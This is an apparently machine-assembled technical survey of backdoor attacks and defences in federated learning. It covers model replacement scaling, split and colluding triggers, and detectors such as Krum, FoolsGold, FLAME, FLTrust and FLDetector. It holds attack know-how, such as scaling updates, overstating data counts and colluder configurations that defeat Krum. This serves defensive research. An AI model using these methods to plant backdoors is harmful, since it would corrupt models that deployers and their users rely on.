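# Identifying several malicious clients and recovering backdoor triggers in federated learning

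## Backdoors in federated learning and the defender's two tasks

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. A central server sends the clients a shared model, each client trains it on its own data, and the server combines the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) lists some later uses: next-word prediction on Google's Android keyboard, credit risk prediction at WeBank, and a drug discovery project among more than ten pharmaceutical companies.

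Because the data never leave the clients, nobody else can check what a client trained on. A few malicious clients can therefore train the shared model to follow a hidden rule that serves them. A defender wants to know which clients did this and what the rule is.

### One training round

At the start of round $t$ the server holds the global model $w_t$, which is a long list of numbers (the network's weights). It picks some of the clients, usually at random, and sends them $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ trains the model for a few passes over its own data and ends up with slightly different weights $w_k$. It returns the difference, $\Delta_k = w_k - w_t$, known as its model update. The server then combines the updates. The standard rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg:

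$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples at client $k$, $n$ is the total across the clients in the round, and $\eta$ is the server learning rate, which sets how far the global model moves. When $\eta = 1$, the new global model is the weighted average of the local models.

The weights $n_k/n$ are a weakness because the server relies on each client to report its own $n_k$. For this reason, *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, gives every client the same weight.

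In the plain version of the protocol, the server receives every client's update in full and knows who sent it, but it never receives the training data or labels and cannot observe the training. This rules out many older defences, because methods built for centralised training often need full access to the data and the training process (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2025, *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning*). The updates themselves can also reveal private information. McMahan and colleagues mention a simple model based on word counts, where the non-zero entries of a client's gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. Some systems therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

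### What a backdoor is, and how to measure one

Suppose a model sorts photographs into ten classes, including "cat", "ship" and "truck". A malicious client copies some of its own photographs, pastes a small yellow square into the corner of each copy, and labels the copies "truck". It then trains on both the altered copies and its ordinary photographs. The resulting model still recognises cats and ships, but it classifies a cat with the yellow square in the corner as "truck".

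The hidden behaviour is the backdoor, the yellow square is the trigger, and "truck" is the target label. Triggers need not be patches. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made a model classify green cars as birds, and made a word predictor finish certain sentences with a word the attacker chose. Neither attack requires anyone to tamper with the input when the model is in use.

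Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target label. For ASR, *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) counts only inputs whose true class is not the target. If the target label is "truck", a picture of a truck with a yellow square on it should be classified as "truck" anyway, so that result is no evidence of a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did not exclude such inputs in one of their tests, and they recorded a "backdoor accuracy" of 10% for an attack that had failed completely, because a tenth of the pictures showed the target class.

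A competent attacker wants both numbers high. If clean accuracy fell, someone would notice and stop using the model. Testing the model on ordinary pictures doesn't reveal the backdoor as long as clean accuracy stays high.

### Dilution and model replacement

FedAvg gives some protection by accident. Suppose ten clients with equal weights take part in a round, the server learning rate is 1, and one client is malicious. It has trained a backdoored model $X$ and returns the honest difference $X - w_t$. The server divides everything by ten:

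$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \tfrac{1}{10}(X - w_t) + \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{\text{benign}} \Delta_k$$

Once the global model has nearly finished learning, the benign updates point in scattered directions and roughly cancel. The global model therefore moves about a tenth of the way towards $X$, and later rounds of benign training undo even that. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this naive attack was very slow and worked only if the server selected the attacker often.

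Their remedy, model replacement, was to multiply the update before sending it. With a factor of ten, the division by ten cancels out and the new global model is approximately $X$. If four of the ten clients collude and push towards the same $X$, each needs a factor of only 2.5, because $4 \times 2.5 / 10 = 1$. In general, $a$ attackers among $m$ equally weighted clients need a factor of $m/(a\eta)$ each.

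Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a factor of 100 in their 2018 experiments because their server divided by all 100 simulated participants, although only ten took part in each round. An ordinary round therefore moved the global model only a tenth of the way towards the average of the ten. With the factor of 100, one malicious client raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% in a single round, though it then gradually declined. Accuracy on the main task did not fall. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, an attacker who controlled 1% of the participants and used model replacement did as well as one who controlled 20% and only poisoned training data.

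An attacker can also get the same effect without changing its update, by overstating how many examples it has. In *FedDefender*, Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023) simulated 20 clients under data-weighted FedAvg, and their single attacker failed to implant the backdoor when it reported its true number of examples. They then had it overstate the number twentyfold. If all 20 clients hold equal amounts of data, this raises the attacker's weight in the average from 5% to about 51%.

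Large multipliers are conspicuous, and simple countermeasures now deal with them. One is norm clipping, where the server limits the length of each update, treated as a vector. In tests by Dao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a scaled attack confined to a single round reached an ASR of 99.4% against plain FedAvg and 0.0% against norm clipping. The same defence did little against attackers who poisoned repeatedly without scaling their updates. When 10% of the clients were malicious and poisoned whenever the server selected them over 300 rounds, ASR was 58.2% under FedAvg and 48.9% under norm clipping. On a handwriting dataset, ASR rose from 65.2% under FedAvg to 66.9% under norm clipping. An attacker who controls several clients and can poison over many rounds therefore doesn't need a large multiplier, and the size of an update is then a poor clue to whether its sender is malicious.

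### Why honest clients also look odd

If every client held a random sample of the same pool of data, honest updates would resemble each other and a malicious one might stand out. Such data are independent and identically distributed (IID). In practice, the distribution of data usually differs between clients, so the data are non-IID. In the photograph example, one honest client might be a haulage firm whose pictures are mostly trucks, and another a vet whose pictures are mostly cats and dogs. Their updates will differ a great deal because each pulls the model towards its own classes.

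The haulage firm is hard to distinguish from a malicious client because its honest training, like the backdoor, pushes the global model towards answering "truck". Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*. They scored clients by how much each had contributed to a particular misclassification, and benign clients with many examples of the target label received high scores, as did the malicious ones.

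Researchers usually create non-IID data artificially. McMahan and colleagues sorted a set of handwritten digits by label, cut it into 200 pieces and gave each of 100 clients two pieces, so that most clients had examples of only two digits. A more common method today draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller parameter $\alpha$ makes the mixes more skewed. Dao and colleagues found values from 0.2 to 0.9 in the papers they compared. Detection results at different values of $\alpha$ are hard to compare, because a smaller $\alpha$ produces more honest clients with unusual data, which are harder to distinguish from malicious ones.

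### Who is malicious, and what the defender has

In the usual threat model, the attacker fully controls some of the clients. These may be genuine clients it has taken over or, as Cao and colleagues note, fake ones it has added. The attacker chooses their training data, their training procedure and the weights they send back, and can change its approach from round to round. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) also assumes that the attacker can coordinate its clients and edit an update after training to get it past the server's checks. The attacker cannot change the server's aggregation rule or interfere with the training of benign clients.

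Papers differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Dao and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know how the server aggregates updates. Cao and colleagues assume that it does, and they test their defence against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. The second assumption is safer for judging a defence, because a method that works only while it is secret may not work for long.

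Most work also assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Many detection methods depend on this assumption because they treat the largest group of similar updates as benign. Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) state it explicitly in *FedSurrogate*. They also assume an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol but may try to learn what it can from the updates it receives.

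A server with some clean data of its own, which Cao and colleagues call root data, is in a stronger position. With fewer than 100 root examples, their method trained models as accurate as attack-free FedAvg even when 40% to 60% of the clients were malicious and used an adaptive attack. Abacha and colleagues object that such data are often unavailable, and Dao and colleagues go further, saying that the assumption contradicts the privacy guarantees that motivate federated learning. The objection probably has more force for tasks involving private messages, where even a hundred representative examples are difficult to obtain, than for tasks involving photographs, where a hundred labelled examples can be collected in an afternoon. Cao and colleagues' method also works well only if the root data do not differ too much from the clients' data.

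### The two tasks

A defender's first task is to identify every malicious client without flagging benign ones. Success is measured by the false positive rate, which is the share of benign clients wrongly flagged, and the false negative rate, which is the share of malicious clients missed. The second task is to recover the trigger and its target label from the trained model. In the running example, the defender would need to discover that a yellow square in the corner makes the model predict "truck". Gill and colleagues looked for one attacker per round by comparing how client models respond to random inputs, and they listed both tasks as future work.

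When there may be several attackers, the server does not know how many malicious clients are present in a given round. In Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, ten of 100 clients are malicious, and ten clients are drawn at random each round. About 33% of rounds therefore contain no malicious client, 41% contain one, and 26% contain two or more. A detector that always accuses exactly one client would accuse an innocent client in every round of the first kind and miss at least one malicious client in every round of the third.

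False accusations also add up quickly because most clients are benign. In that same population, a false positive rate of 10% means flagging nine innocent clients, against at most ten malicious ones. Abacha and colleagues report keeping the rate below 10% on non-IID data, and put the nearest comparably effective method at 31% to 32%, which here would mean about 28 innocent clients. When the server excludes an innocent client, training loses that client's data, and the haulage firm may be the only client with many trucks.

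A server can block a backdoor without doing either task. Norm clipping applies the same size limit to every client's update. Another rule takes the median of each weight across clients, which discards extreme values regardless of who sent them. *FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) uses trigger recovery but never sorts clients into trusted and untrusted. Benign clients search the global model for patterns that flip its predictions, then train on images carrying those patterns with the correct labels. In experiments where attackers were present continuously, *FLIP* reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to around 15%, while most rival defences left it at 100%.

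Identifying malicious clients lets the server exclude them. Federated models often continue training after deployment, so a malicious client can attack again in a later round if the server has only limited its influence. Identification also makes the model easier to repair. *FedRecover* (2022) describes a server that removes the detected clients and rebuilds the global model from stored records of earlier rounds, estimating most of the remaining clients' updates instead of asking them to repeat the work. Identification can also establish accountability, as in the work of Jia and colleagues, who start from a deployed model that has misclassified a triggered input and trace the error to the clients responsible.

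A recovered trigger also lets the defender test whether a repair worked, by stamping the pattern on clean pictures and checking whether the model still classifies them as "truck". The defender can use the trigger to make training examples for hardening the model, as in FLIP. Until the model is hardened, the target label indicates which predictions to distrust.

Succeeding at one task does not accomplish the other. Correctly identifying the malicious clients does not remove the backdoor from the global model's weights. The defender also cannot tell from a correctly recovered trigger, such as a yellow square, which clients planted it, because the server has already averaged all participants' updates by the time the backdoor appears in the global model.

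## What several colluding clients can do

An attacker who controls several clients can train them all on the same trigger and target label, divide one trigger among them, or give each client its own backdoor. This choice affects how closely the malicious updates resemble each other and how many patterns a defender has to recover.

### What colluders share or divide

In the simplest arrangement, every malicious client uses the same full trigger. Four clients paste the complete yellow square onto some of their photographs and label the copies "truck". They have to agree on the square and the label beforehand, but they don't need to communicate during training. The server then receives poisoned updates in more rounds than it would from a lone attacker, and each update can be less extreme. However, clients who teach the model the same thing tend to send similar updates, which can help the defender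 detect them. A defence called FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients who keep sending similar updates over many rounds.

Colluders may also share their training data. Dao and colleagues found that this greatly affects how well some attacks work and how long they last, although most papers ignore it.

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) instead proposed a distributed backdoor attack, or DBA, in which each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger. One client might paste only the top-left quarter of the yellow square, another only the top-right quarter, and so on, all with the label "truck". The attacker uses the complete square only after the model is in service. As Abacha and colleagues point out, no individual update reveals the full pattern. In this example, a defender who worked out exactly what one malicious client had done would know only a quarter of the trigger.

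Colluding clients can also divide a trigger in data other than images. Xie and colleagues attacked a model that predicts loan status by dividing six columns of the loan records among three clients. Later attacks have divided parts of a graph or time slices of a recording.

A plain split has a weakness. If the server never selects the client with the top-left quarter, that piece never reaches the global model. Overlapping pieces reduce this risk. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, gave a different client every possible combination of pieces short of the complete trigger. With $m$ pieces there are $2^m$ combinations, including the empty one and the complete one, so the attack needs

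$$M = 2^m - 2$$

malicious clients. Four pieces need 14: four clients with one piece, six with two and four with three. Each piece is then in the hands of seven clients, and a defender who catches a few of them has not kept any piece out of training. The cost to the attacker rises quickly, though. Five pieces need 30 clients and six need 62, which would be most of a population of 100. Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *SADBA*, identify this exponential growth as the method's main obstacle in large systems. A cheaper scheme gives each of four clients two neighbouring pieces, so that any three of them cover the whole trigger.

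Other attacks leave the trigger whole and coordinate the updates so that each one looks ordinary but together they implant the backdoor. Checks that examine one update at a time are poorly suited to detecting these attacks. Lian and colleagues note, however, that clients who adjust to each other in every round need a private channel and have to take part at the same time.

Finally, colluders can pursue different targets. *Act in Collusion* describes a 2024 attack in which one adversary controls several clients and gives each its own trigger and target label. For example, a yellow square might make the model predict "truck", and a blue stripe "ship". In *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation*, Hao, Hao and colleagues (2025) produced triggers for every class at once, so a ten-class model could contain ten backdoors. A defender who recovers one trigger from such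 a model cannot assume it is the only one.

Several backdoors in one model can interfere with each other. *Infighting in the Dark* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) simulated two attackers who did not know about each other and wanted different target labels. When one attacker's ASR rose, the other's fell. Defenders can't rely on this interference, because the same paper presents an attack that avoids it, and a single adversary can plan its backdoors together.

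### The original case for splitting

DBA has been the most influential of these arrangements. Xie and colleagues reported that it was more effective, longer-lasting and harder to detect than an ordinary backdoor attack, and many later papers test their defences against it.

The main DBA experiments compared several malicious clients, each with one piece of the trigger, against a single malicious client with the full trigger. The image experiments used four clients with pieces. Each piece had about a quarter of the full trigger's pixels, so the total number of altered pixels was nearly equal in the two attacks, but the number of attackers was not. When the attackers poisoned repeatedly, all of them took part in every round and benign clients filled the remaining places. Four of the ten updates were therefore malicious under DBA, compared with one of ten under the single-client attack.

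In a second version, each attacker submitted one heavily scaled update. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the four DBA clients submitted theirs in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the lone attacker in round 18. Fifty rounds later, DBA's ASR was still 89%, while the lone attacker's was 21%. The gap might be due to splitting the trigger or to DBA having poisoned the model four times instead of once.

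The evidence on detection has the same problem. On MNIST, FoolsGold gave each of the four DBA clients a weight of about 1, the same as the lone attacker, so together they had about four times the influence. On CIFAR-10, their weights averaged 0.46, against 0.79 for the lone attacker. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower weights to the shared target label. The four still had more weight in total (1.82), which Xie and colleagues give as the reason DBA succeeded. This evidence suggests that colluders with different pieces of the trigger can still send somewhat similar updates, and that the attack succeeded on CIFAR-10 largely because there were four of them.

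In an appendix, Xie and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer. They let the lone attacker poison four times, with about a quarter as many poisoned examples in each batch. DBA did better on the loan data and MNIST, while the lone attacker did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They did not consider this test entirely fair, because the lone attacker attacked four times while each DBA client attacked once. When they instead gave the lone attacker a quarter of its data for each update, DBA lasted longer on all three image datasets.

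Results for overlapping pieces are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Liu and colleagues reported that 120 rounds after their attack ended, its ASR on a dataset of German traffic signs was 57.8%, 56.8 points above the baseline. Their scheme uses 14 malicious clients, so it differs from a four-client split in both the number of attackers and how they divide the trigger.

### Separating the split from the number of attackers

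In November 2026, Lian and colleagues published a review of nineteen papers on attacks by several coordinated clients. None of the papers compares splitting a trigger among the attackers with having the same attackers use the full trigger. Twelve also report no purely benign training after the attack, so they cannot show how long a backdoor lasts once poisoning stops.

The review also covers fifteen papers, eleven on defences and four on attacks, that run DBA as a baseline. Four do not state how many clients carry out the attack, and eight do not state whether these clients join every round or only when the server samples them. Among the defence papers that do give numbers, the malicious share ranges from four clients in 40 to six in ten, so two defences reported to withstand DBA may have been tested against very different attacks. None of the fifteen checks whether a single piece of the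 trigger still works after the defence is applied. Lian and colleagues picked these papers deliberately, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field, but the papers come from leading security and machine learning conferences.

Dao and colleagues come close to the missing comparison with a benchmark that tests split-trigger and full-trigger attacks with the same share of malicious clients. They find the split attack weaker. Lian and colleagues object that the benchmark still doesn't equalize how much of the trigger each poisoned example contains.

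They then ran the comparison themselves. They simulated 100 clients with non-IID data (Dirichlet $\alpha = 0.5$), and the server sampled ten per round and averaged their updates with equal weights. The full trigger consisted of four short bars close together in the top-left corner of the image. The three main set-ups were:

- one malicious client trains on the full trigger;
- four malicious clients train on the full trigger;
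- four malicious clients each train on a different bar.

In the main version, the malicious clients submitted poisoned updates whenever the server sampled them during a 200-round window. Only benign clients trained for the next 100 rounds. On average, each client took part in about 20 of the first 200 rounds, so a lone attacker submitted about 20 poisoned updates and four attackers together submitted about 80.

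For each random seed, the set-ups used the same clients, data and sequence of draws. Comparing one client with four, all using the full trigger, therefore measures the effect of adding attackers. Comparing four clients that use the full trigger with four that use one bar each measures the effect of splitting the trigger, because both groups submit the same number of updates, trained on the same poisoned examples, although a single bar alters fewer pixels per example. Another set-up gave each client two neighbouring bars. Including variations in dataset, network, layout and defence, the study has 875 runs.

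The table gives the full trigger's ASR, in per cent, for some of the undefended runs. The first number in each cell is the average at the end of the attack, and the second is the average after 100 benign rounds.

| Dataset and network | One client, full trigger | Four clients, full trigger | Four clients, one bar each | Four clients, two bars each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5 / 17.2 | 87.0 / 53.2 | 86.4 / 43.6 | 88.4 / 56.6 |
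| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3 / 23.7 | 81.1 / 60.8 | 75.4 / 44.3 | 82.4 / 58.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | 29.9 / 19.0 | 94.4 / 79.3 | 40.6 / 25.3 | 94.3 / 79.6 |

Adding attackers raised the ASR in every seed of all 30 comparisons, with average increases of 7.5 to 83.4 points. The largest increases came from runs with 14 attackers, but going from one attacker to four also raised the ASR by up to 64.6 points. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers had a much smaller effect. Where both groups had been tuned equally well, it changed the ASR by between -16.5 and +18.5 points.

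The qualification about tuning accounts for results like the last row of the table, where splitting seems to ruin the attack. Lian and colleagues set the number of passes that malicious clients make over their data to the lowest value that worked for the full trigger. On the small convolutional networks this was two passes, often too few for the networks to learn the bars, and the split attack trailed the full-trigger attack by up to 56.1 points. With six passes for both groups on Fashion-MNIST, the split attack was slightly ahead, by 0.8 points at the end of the attack and 4.9 points after 100 benign rounds.

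They also repeated the staged attack from the DBA paper on CIFAR-10, with scaled updates in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. After 100 further rounds, the split attack retained 8.5 points more ASR than a lone attacker who poisoned once, which reproduces the advantage Xie and colleagues reported. But four clients that each used the full trigger retained 22.8 points more than that lone attacker, and a single client that poisoned four times came within 6.1 points of those four. Most of DBA's advantage in this setting therefore seems to come from poisoning the model four times.

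The same holds for the scheme with 14 overlapping combinations. On CIFAR-10, using 14 attackers instead of one added 48.7 points at the end of the attack and 58.2 points after 100 benign rounds. Giving those 14 clients different combinations instead of the full trigger added only another 1.0 and 9.1 points.

These experiments cover patch triggers on small images, and all the undefended runs use FedAvg. Each configuration has five seeds, so a two-sided sign test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625. The lone attacker was not retuned separately. The effect of adding attackers is so large and consistent that its direction is hard to doubt. The smaller effects of splitting are less certain, and may not carry over to triggers made of words or to attackers who optimise their triggers during training.

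### What the model learns from the pieces

One might expect a split trigger to work only when every piece is present. An example from Xie and colleagues is consistent with this. Their poisoned model classified a handwritten 4 correctly when they added any one of the trigger's four pieces, but classified it as a 2, the target label, when they added all four.

Lian and colleagues tested this by measuring the ASR for all 15 combinations of the four bars. The best single bar reached a median of 86% of the full trigger's ASR in models trained on separate bars, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. These medians exclude models in which the full trigger had an ASR below 50%. A single bar reached an ASR of at least 80% in 19 of the 60 models trained on separate bars and in none of the 60 trained on the full trigger.

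They also looked for models that behaved like a combination lock, which they defined as an ASR of at least 80% with all four bars and at most 20% with any smaller combination. They found none, even among the models trained on the full trigger.

This is less surprising given what each client trains on. The client with the top-left bar has pictures that contain only that part of the trigger, all labelled with the target, so its training teaches the model to respond to the bar alone. Averaging then combines four such associations in one global model. Each was trained to work by itself, though they can reinforce each other when all the bars are present.

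### Where the pieces are

The effect of splitting the trigger also depends on the distance between the pieces. In the original DBA layout, the bars are only a few pixels apart. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, the split attack in this layout had an ASR 9.6 points lower than the full-trigger attack after 100 benign rounds. With the bars eight pixels apart, its ASR was 3.8 points higher, and with one bar in each corner of the image, it was 16.6 points higher. Moving the bars from the original layout to the corners raised the ASR by 28.5 points for the split attack but by only 2.3 points for clients who trained on all the bars.

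With the corner layout, the split attack also did better on a second network, on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and, by a small margin, on traffic signs. But on the small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with only two passes over the data, it was about 63 points behind at the end of the attack. Lian and colleagues did not repeat those runs with more passes.

Xie and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2020, because attacks with the pieces in the four corners had a low ASR in their image experiments. They suggested that convolutional networks, which process small neighbourhoods of an image, could not recognise such widely separated pieces as one trigger. But the network does not have to do so if each piece works on its own. The disagreement may instead come from the attack schedule, since Xie and colleagues tested the corners with a few scaled updates and Lian and colleagues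 used repeated, unscaled poisoning. Nobody has shown whether the later result is due to the distance between the pieces or their position at the edge of the picture. Lian and colleagues treat their corner runs as exploratory because they added them after seeing their main results.

A defender would be unwise to assume that the pieces of the trigger are close together. Defences have usually been tested against the compact layout, which appears to be the one where splitting the trigger helps the attacker least.

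### What this means for finding clients and triggers

A server that detects colluding clients by comparing their updates will rarely receive those updates in the same round. With four malicious clients among 100 and ten clients sampled at random per round, about 65% of rounds contain no malicious client, 30% contain exactly one and 5% contain two or more. All four appear together in about one round in 18,700. In the DBA paper's repeated attack, all four took part in every round. A detector that looks for a group of similar updates within a round may therefore do well in that experiment but find no group under random sampling, unless it keeps evidence from earlier rounds.

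Even with such records, the colluders may not form one group. Clients who divide a trigger still share a target label, which probably explains FoolsGold's lower weights on CIFAR-10. Clients with different triggers and different targets don't share even a label. Split attacks can still be detected, and in Lian and colleagues' tests, defences that filter updates stopped them about as well as full-trigger attacks. But when a detector finds one colluder, the others may not look like it. They still have to be found, because a backdoor trained on one bar of a trigger does not depend on the clients who trained on the other bars.

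A trigger split into pieces is also harder to recover in full. Suppose a defender searches the global model for a small pattern that turns other pictures into "truck", and finds one quarter of the yellow square. The search appears to have succeeded, but the other three quarters may work nearly as well, and removing the model's response to one quarter does not necessarily remove its response to the others. In the repair test by Lian and colleagues, the single bars did lose their effect along with the full trigger, but the test covered only a few repair methods. A researcher running a simulation knows the full trigger and can check every combination of its pieces, which takes 15 tests for four pieces. A defender in practice does not know how many pieces there are, and has to keep searching after the first success.

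Recovering the pieces separately could also help identify the malicious clients, since in DBA each piece belongs to a single client. But every client starts local training from a global model that may already respond to all the pieces, so a benign client's model can respond to a recovered piece too. The defender would have to measure whether local training strengthened or weakened that response.

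## Picking out malicious clients from their model updates

In the plain protocol, the server's main evidence about a client is the client's model update. The server can treat each update as a vector, with a length and a direction, and measure the distance or angle between any two. The usual measure of angle is cosine similarity, which is 1 for updates that point the same way, 0 for updates at right angles and -1 for updates that point in opposite directions. Detection rules use these measurements to compare an update with a reference, which may be the other clients' updates in that round, the client's own earlier updates or an update that the server computes itself.

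### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no rule that combines the clients' updates linearly, such as averaging, tolerates even one Byzantine participant, meaning one who may send anything at all. Such a participant can send an update large enough to outweigh everyone else's. The paper's alternative, Krum, selects one update that lies close to many others and discards the rest.

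Suppose the server receives $n$ updates and allows for $f$ malicious ones. Krum gives each update the score

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $\Delta_i$. The update with the lowest score becomes the global update. Krum's guarantee requires $n > 2f + 2$, as *ByzSecAgg* (2023) explains, along with conditions on the learning rate and on the honest updates.

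Suppose 11 clients take part and four of them collude by sending identical updates. The inequality holds, since 11 is greater than 10, and each score sums the five smallest squared distances. Let the squared distance be 4 between any two honest updates, and 9 between a colluder's update and any honest one. An honest client scores $5 \times 4 = 20$. A colluder's five smallest squared distances are three zeros, to the other colluders, and two nines, to honest clients, so it scores $3 \times 0 + 2 \times 9 = 18$. Krum picks a colluder, even though its update is about twice as far from the honest average as any honest update is.

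More generally, if $h$ is the squared distance between honest updates and $D$ the squared distance from the colluders to the honest clients, $f$ identical colluders win when

$$(n - 2f - 1)\,D < (n - f - 2)\,h$$

With 11 clients, a lone attacker has to be closer to the honest clients than they are to each other ($D < h$). Two colluders can be slightly further away ($D < 1.17h$), and four can be much further away ($D < 2.5h$). Non-IID data increase $h$, so colluders can be even further away.

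Small changes to the rule can change whether Krum picks an attacker. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a version that discards the $f$ furthest updates instead of $f+1$, so each score includes one more neighbour. In the example, honest clients would then score 24 and colluders 27, and Krum would pick an honest client. The original rule would also have picked an honest client if the server had wrongly allowed for only two attackers, because each score would have covered seven neighbours (33 for honest clients, 36 for colluders). Allowing for more attackers means each score covers fewer neighbours, which helps a small, tight group.

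Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates instead of keeping one. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a version that averages up to $n-f$ of them. If the server in the example averaged the seven updates with the lowest original Krum scores, it would include updates from all four colluders and three honest clients. Malicious updates would make up 57% of those averaged, compared with 36% under plain averaging.

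### Similarity over time

FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed in 2018, treats lasting similarity as a sign of collusion, since honest clients with different data should vary more. The server adds up each client's updates over the rounds to get a history $H_i$, and the client's weight depends on its closest match:

$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} \cos(H_i, H_j)$$

Further steps rescale the weights and protect honest clients that resemble a colluder. The four colluders in the Krum example have a cosine similarity of 1 with each other, so each gets a weight of zero.

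Krum and FoolsGold fail in different cases. Krum rejects a lone attacker whose update lies further out than the honest ones, but FoolsGold may give that attacker full weight because no other client sends a similar update. Four colluders who send identical updates defeat Krum because their updates are so close together, which is the pattern FoolsGold penalises. FoolsGold can also penalise honest clients for being similar. If two vets have the same mix of cats and dogs, the similarity of their updates counts in their favour under Krum but against them under FoolsGold.

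FoolsGold also has to track each client across rounds, so an attacker who can rejoin under new identities starts again with no history.

Abacha and colleagues tested FoolsGold with 20 clients, four of them malicious, on non-IID data ($\alpha = 0.5$). They counted a client as flagged if FoolsGold gave it a weight below 0.5. On MNIST, FoolsGold flagged at least 97.5% of malicious clients and 7% to 8% of benign ones. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, it flagged only 29% to 35% of malicious clients and about 27% of benign ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

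With FoolsGold, the average attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 was 0.5% with IID data and 25.9% with non-IID data. The researchers attribute the higher rate to benign updates that happen to align on non-IID data. But by that reasoning, one would expect FoolsGold to do worse with IID data, where all honest clients resemble each other. Knowing how different the honest clients' data are is therefore not enough to predict whether FoolsGold will work.

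### Clustering, clipping and noise

FLAME, published by Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues in 2022, filters out updates that appear malicious, then limits the damage from any malicious ones that remain. The server computes the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of updates. It then clusters the updates with HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups without a preset number of them. The server keeps the group containing more than half of the clients and rejects all other updates. Finally, it shortens any accepted update longer than the median update and adds random noise to the new global model.

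In the tests by Abacha and colleagues, FLAME flagged at least 99.8% of malicious clients on all four datasets, but it also flagged 31% to 32% of benign clients. That is about five of the 16 benign clients, leaving 11, the smallest possible majority of the 20 clients. The rate for benign clients hardly changed between handwritten digits and photographs in 100 classes, which suggests that FLAME kept the smallest group its rule allowed in nearly every round, regardless of the benign clients' data.

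The rejections lowered clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 83.3% under FLAME and 90.1% under FedAvg with no defense, although the noise FLAME adds probably accounts for some of the difference.

### Agreement with root data

FLTrust, the 2020 method by Cao and colleagues, does not take its reference from the clients. In each round the server trains the global model on its own root data and obtains an update $\Delta_0$. It gives each client a trust score

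$$T_i = \max(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0))$$

and rescales every client's update to the length of $\Delta_0$. The global update is the average of the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores. A client whose update points away from the server's gets a score of zero, and a client cannot gain influence by sending a longer update. Since the reference is the server's own, FLTrust can work without an honest majority.

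However, a malicious client usually trains on ordinary photographs too, so its update mostly serves the main task and points in roughly the same direction as $\Delta_0$. When Lian and colleagues gave FLTrust 100 root images on CIFAR-10, it accepted 58% to 64% of malicious updates. On MNIST, it accepted 10% to 12%.

An update counts as admitted if it has any positive weight, so these percentages overstate the attackers' influence. They also depend on implementation details. In the first version of the experiment, the vectors that the defences compared included batch-normalisation statistics (running averages that some networks keep about their inputs), and FLTrust admitted about 26% of malicious updates on CIFAR-10. Excluding those statistics raised the share to about 60%.

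### Consistency across rounds

FLDetector, from 2022, compares a client with its own past. The server predicts each update from the client's previous one and from how far the global model has moved since:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{i,t} = \Delta_{i,t-1} + \hat{B}_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $\hat{B}_t$ is an estimate, based on earlier rounds, of how updates shift as the global model changes. The server measures the gap between each client's predicted and actual updates, averages it over recent rounds and checks whether the clients fall into separate groups. If they do, it splits them in two and flags the group with the larger gaps. The idea is that manipulated updates are less predictable than those of honest clients, who follow the same training procedure every round.

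Jia and colleagues tested FLDetector in 2024 on 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, all taking part in every round. Under what they call the scaling attack, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.40, compared with 0.80 for a detector that flags no one. It missed 17 of the 20 malicious clients and flagged 43 of the 80 benign ones.

The default scaling factor in these experiments was 1, so the malicious clients poisoned their data but did not enlarge their updates, despite the attack's name. Jia and colleagues argue that FLDetector fundamentally cannot detect such clients, because they follow the training procedure on poisoned data. In their own results for the same attack on MNIST, however, FLDetector's accuracy was 0.96, with a false positive rate of 3.8% and a false negative rate of 5%. Poisoned data evidently makes updates less predictable in some settings, but a defender cannot rely on this.

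FLDetector's detection accuracy was zero on three image datasets against another attack, in which malicious clients calculate their updates to look ordinary. It separated benign and malicious clients perfectly, but it flagged all the benign ones and cleared all the malicious ones because the benign clients had larger prediction gaps.

### Alignment of directions and signs

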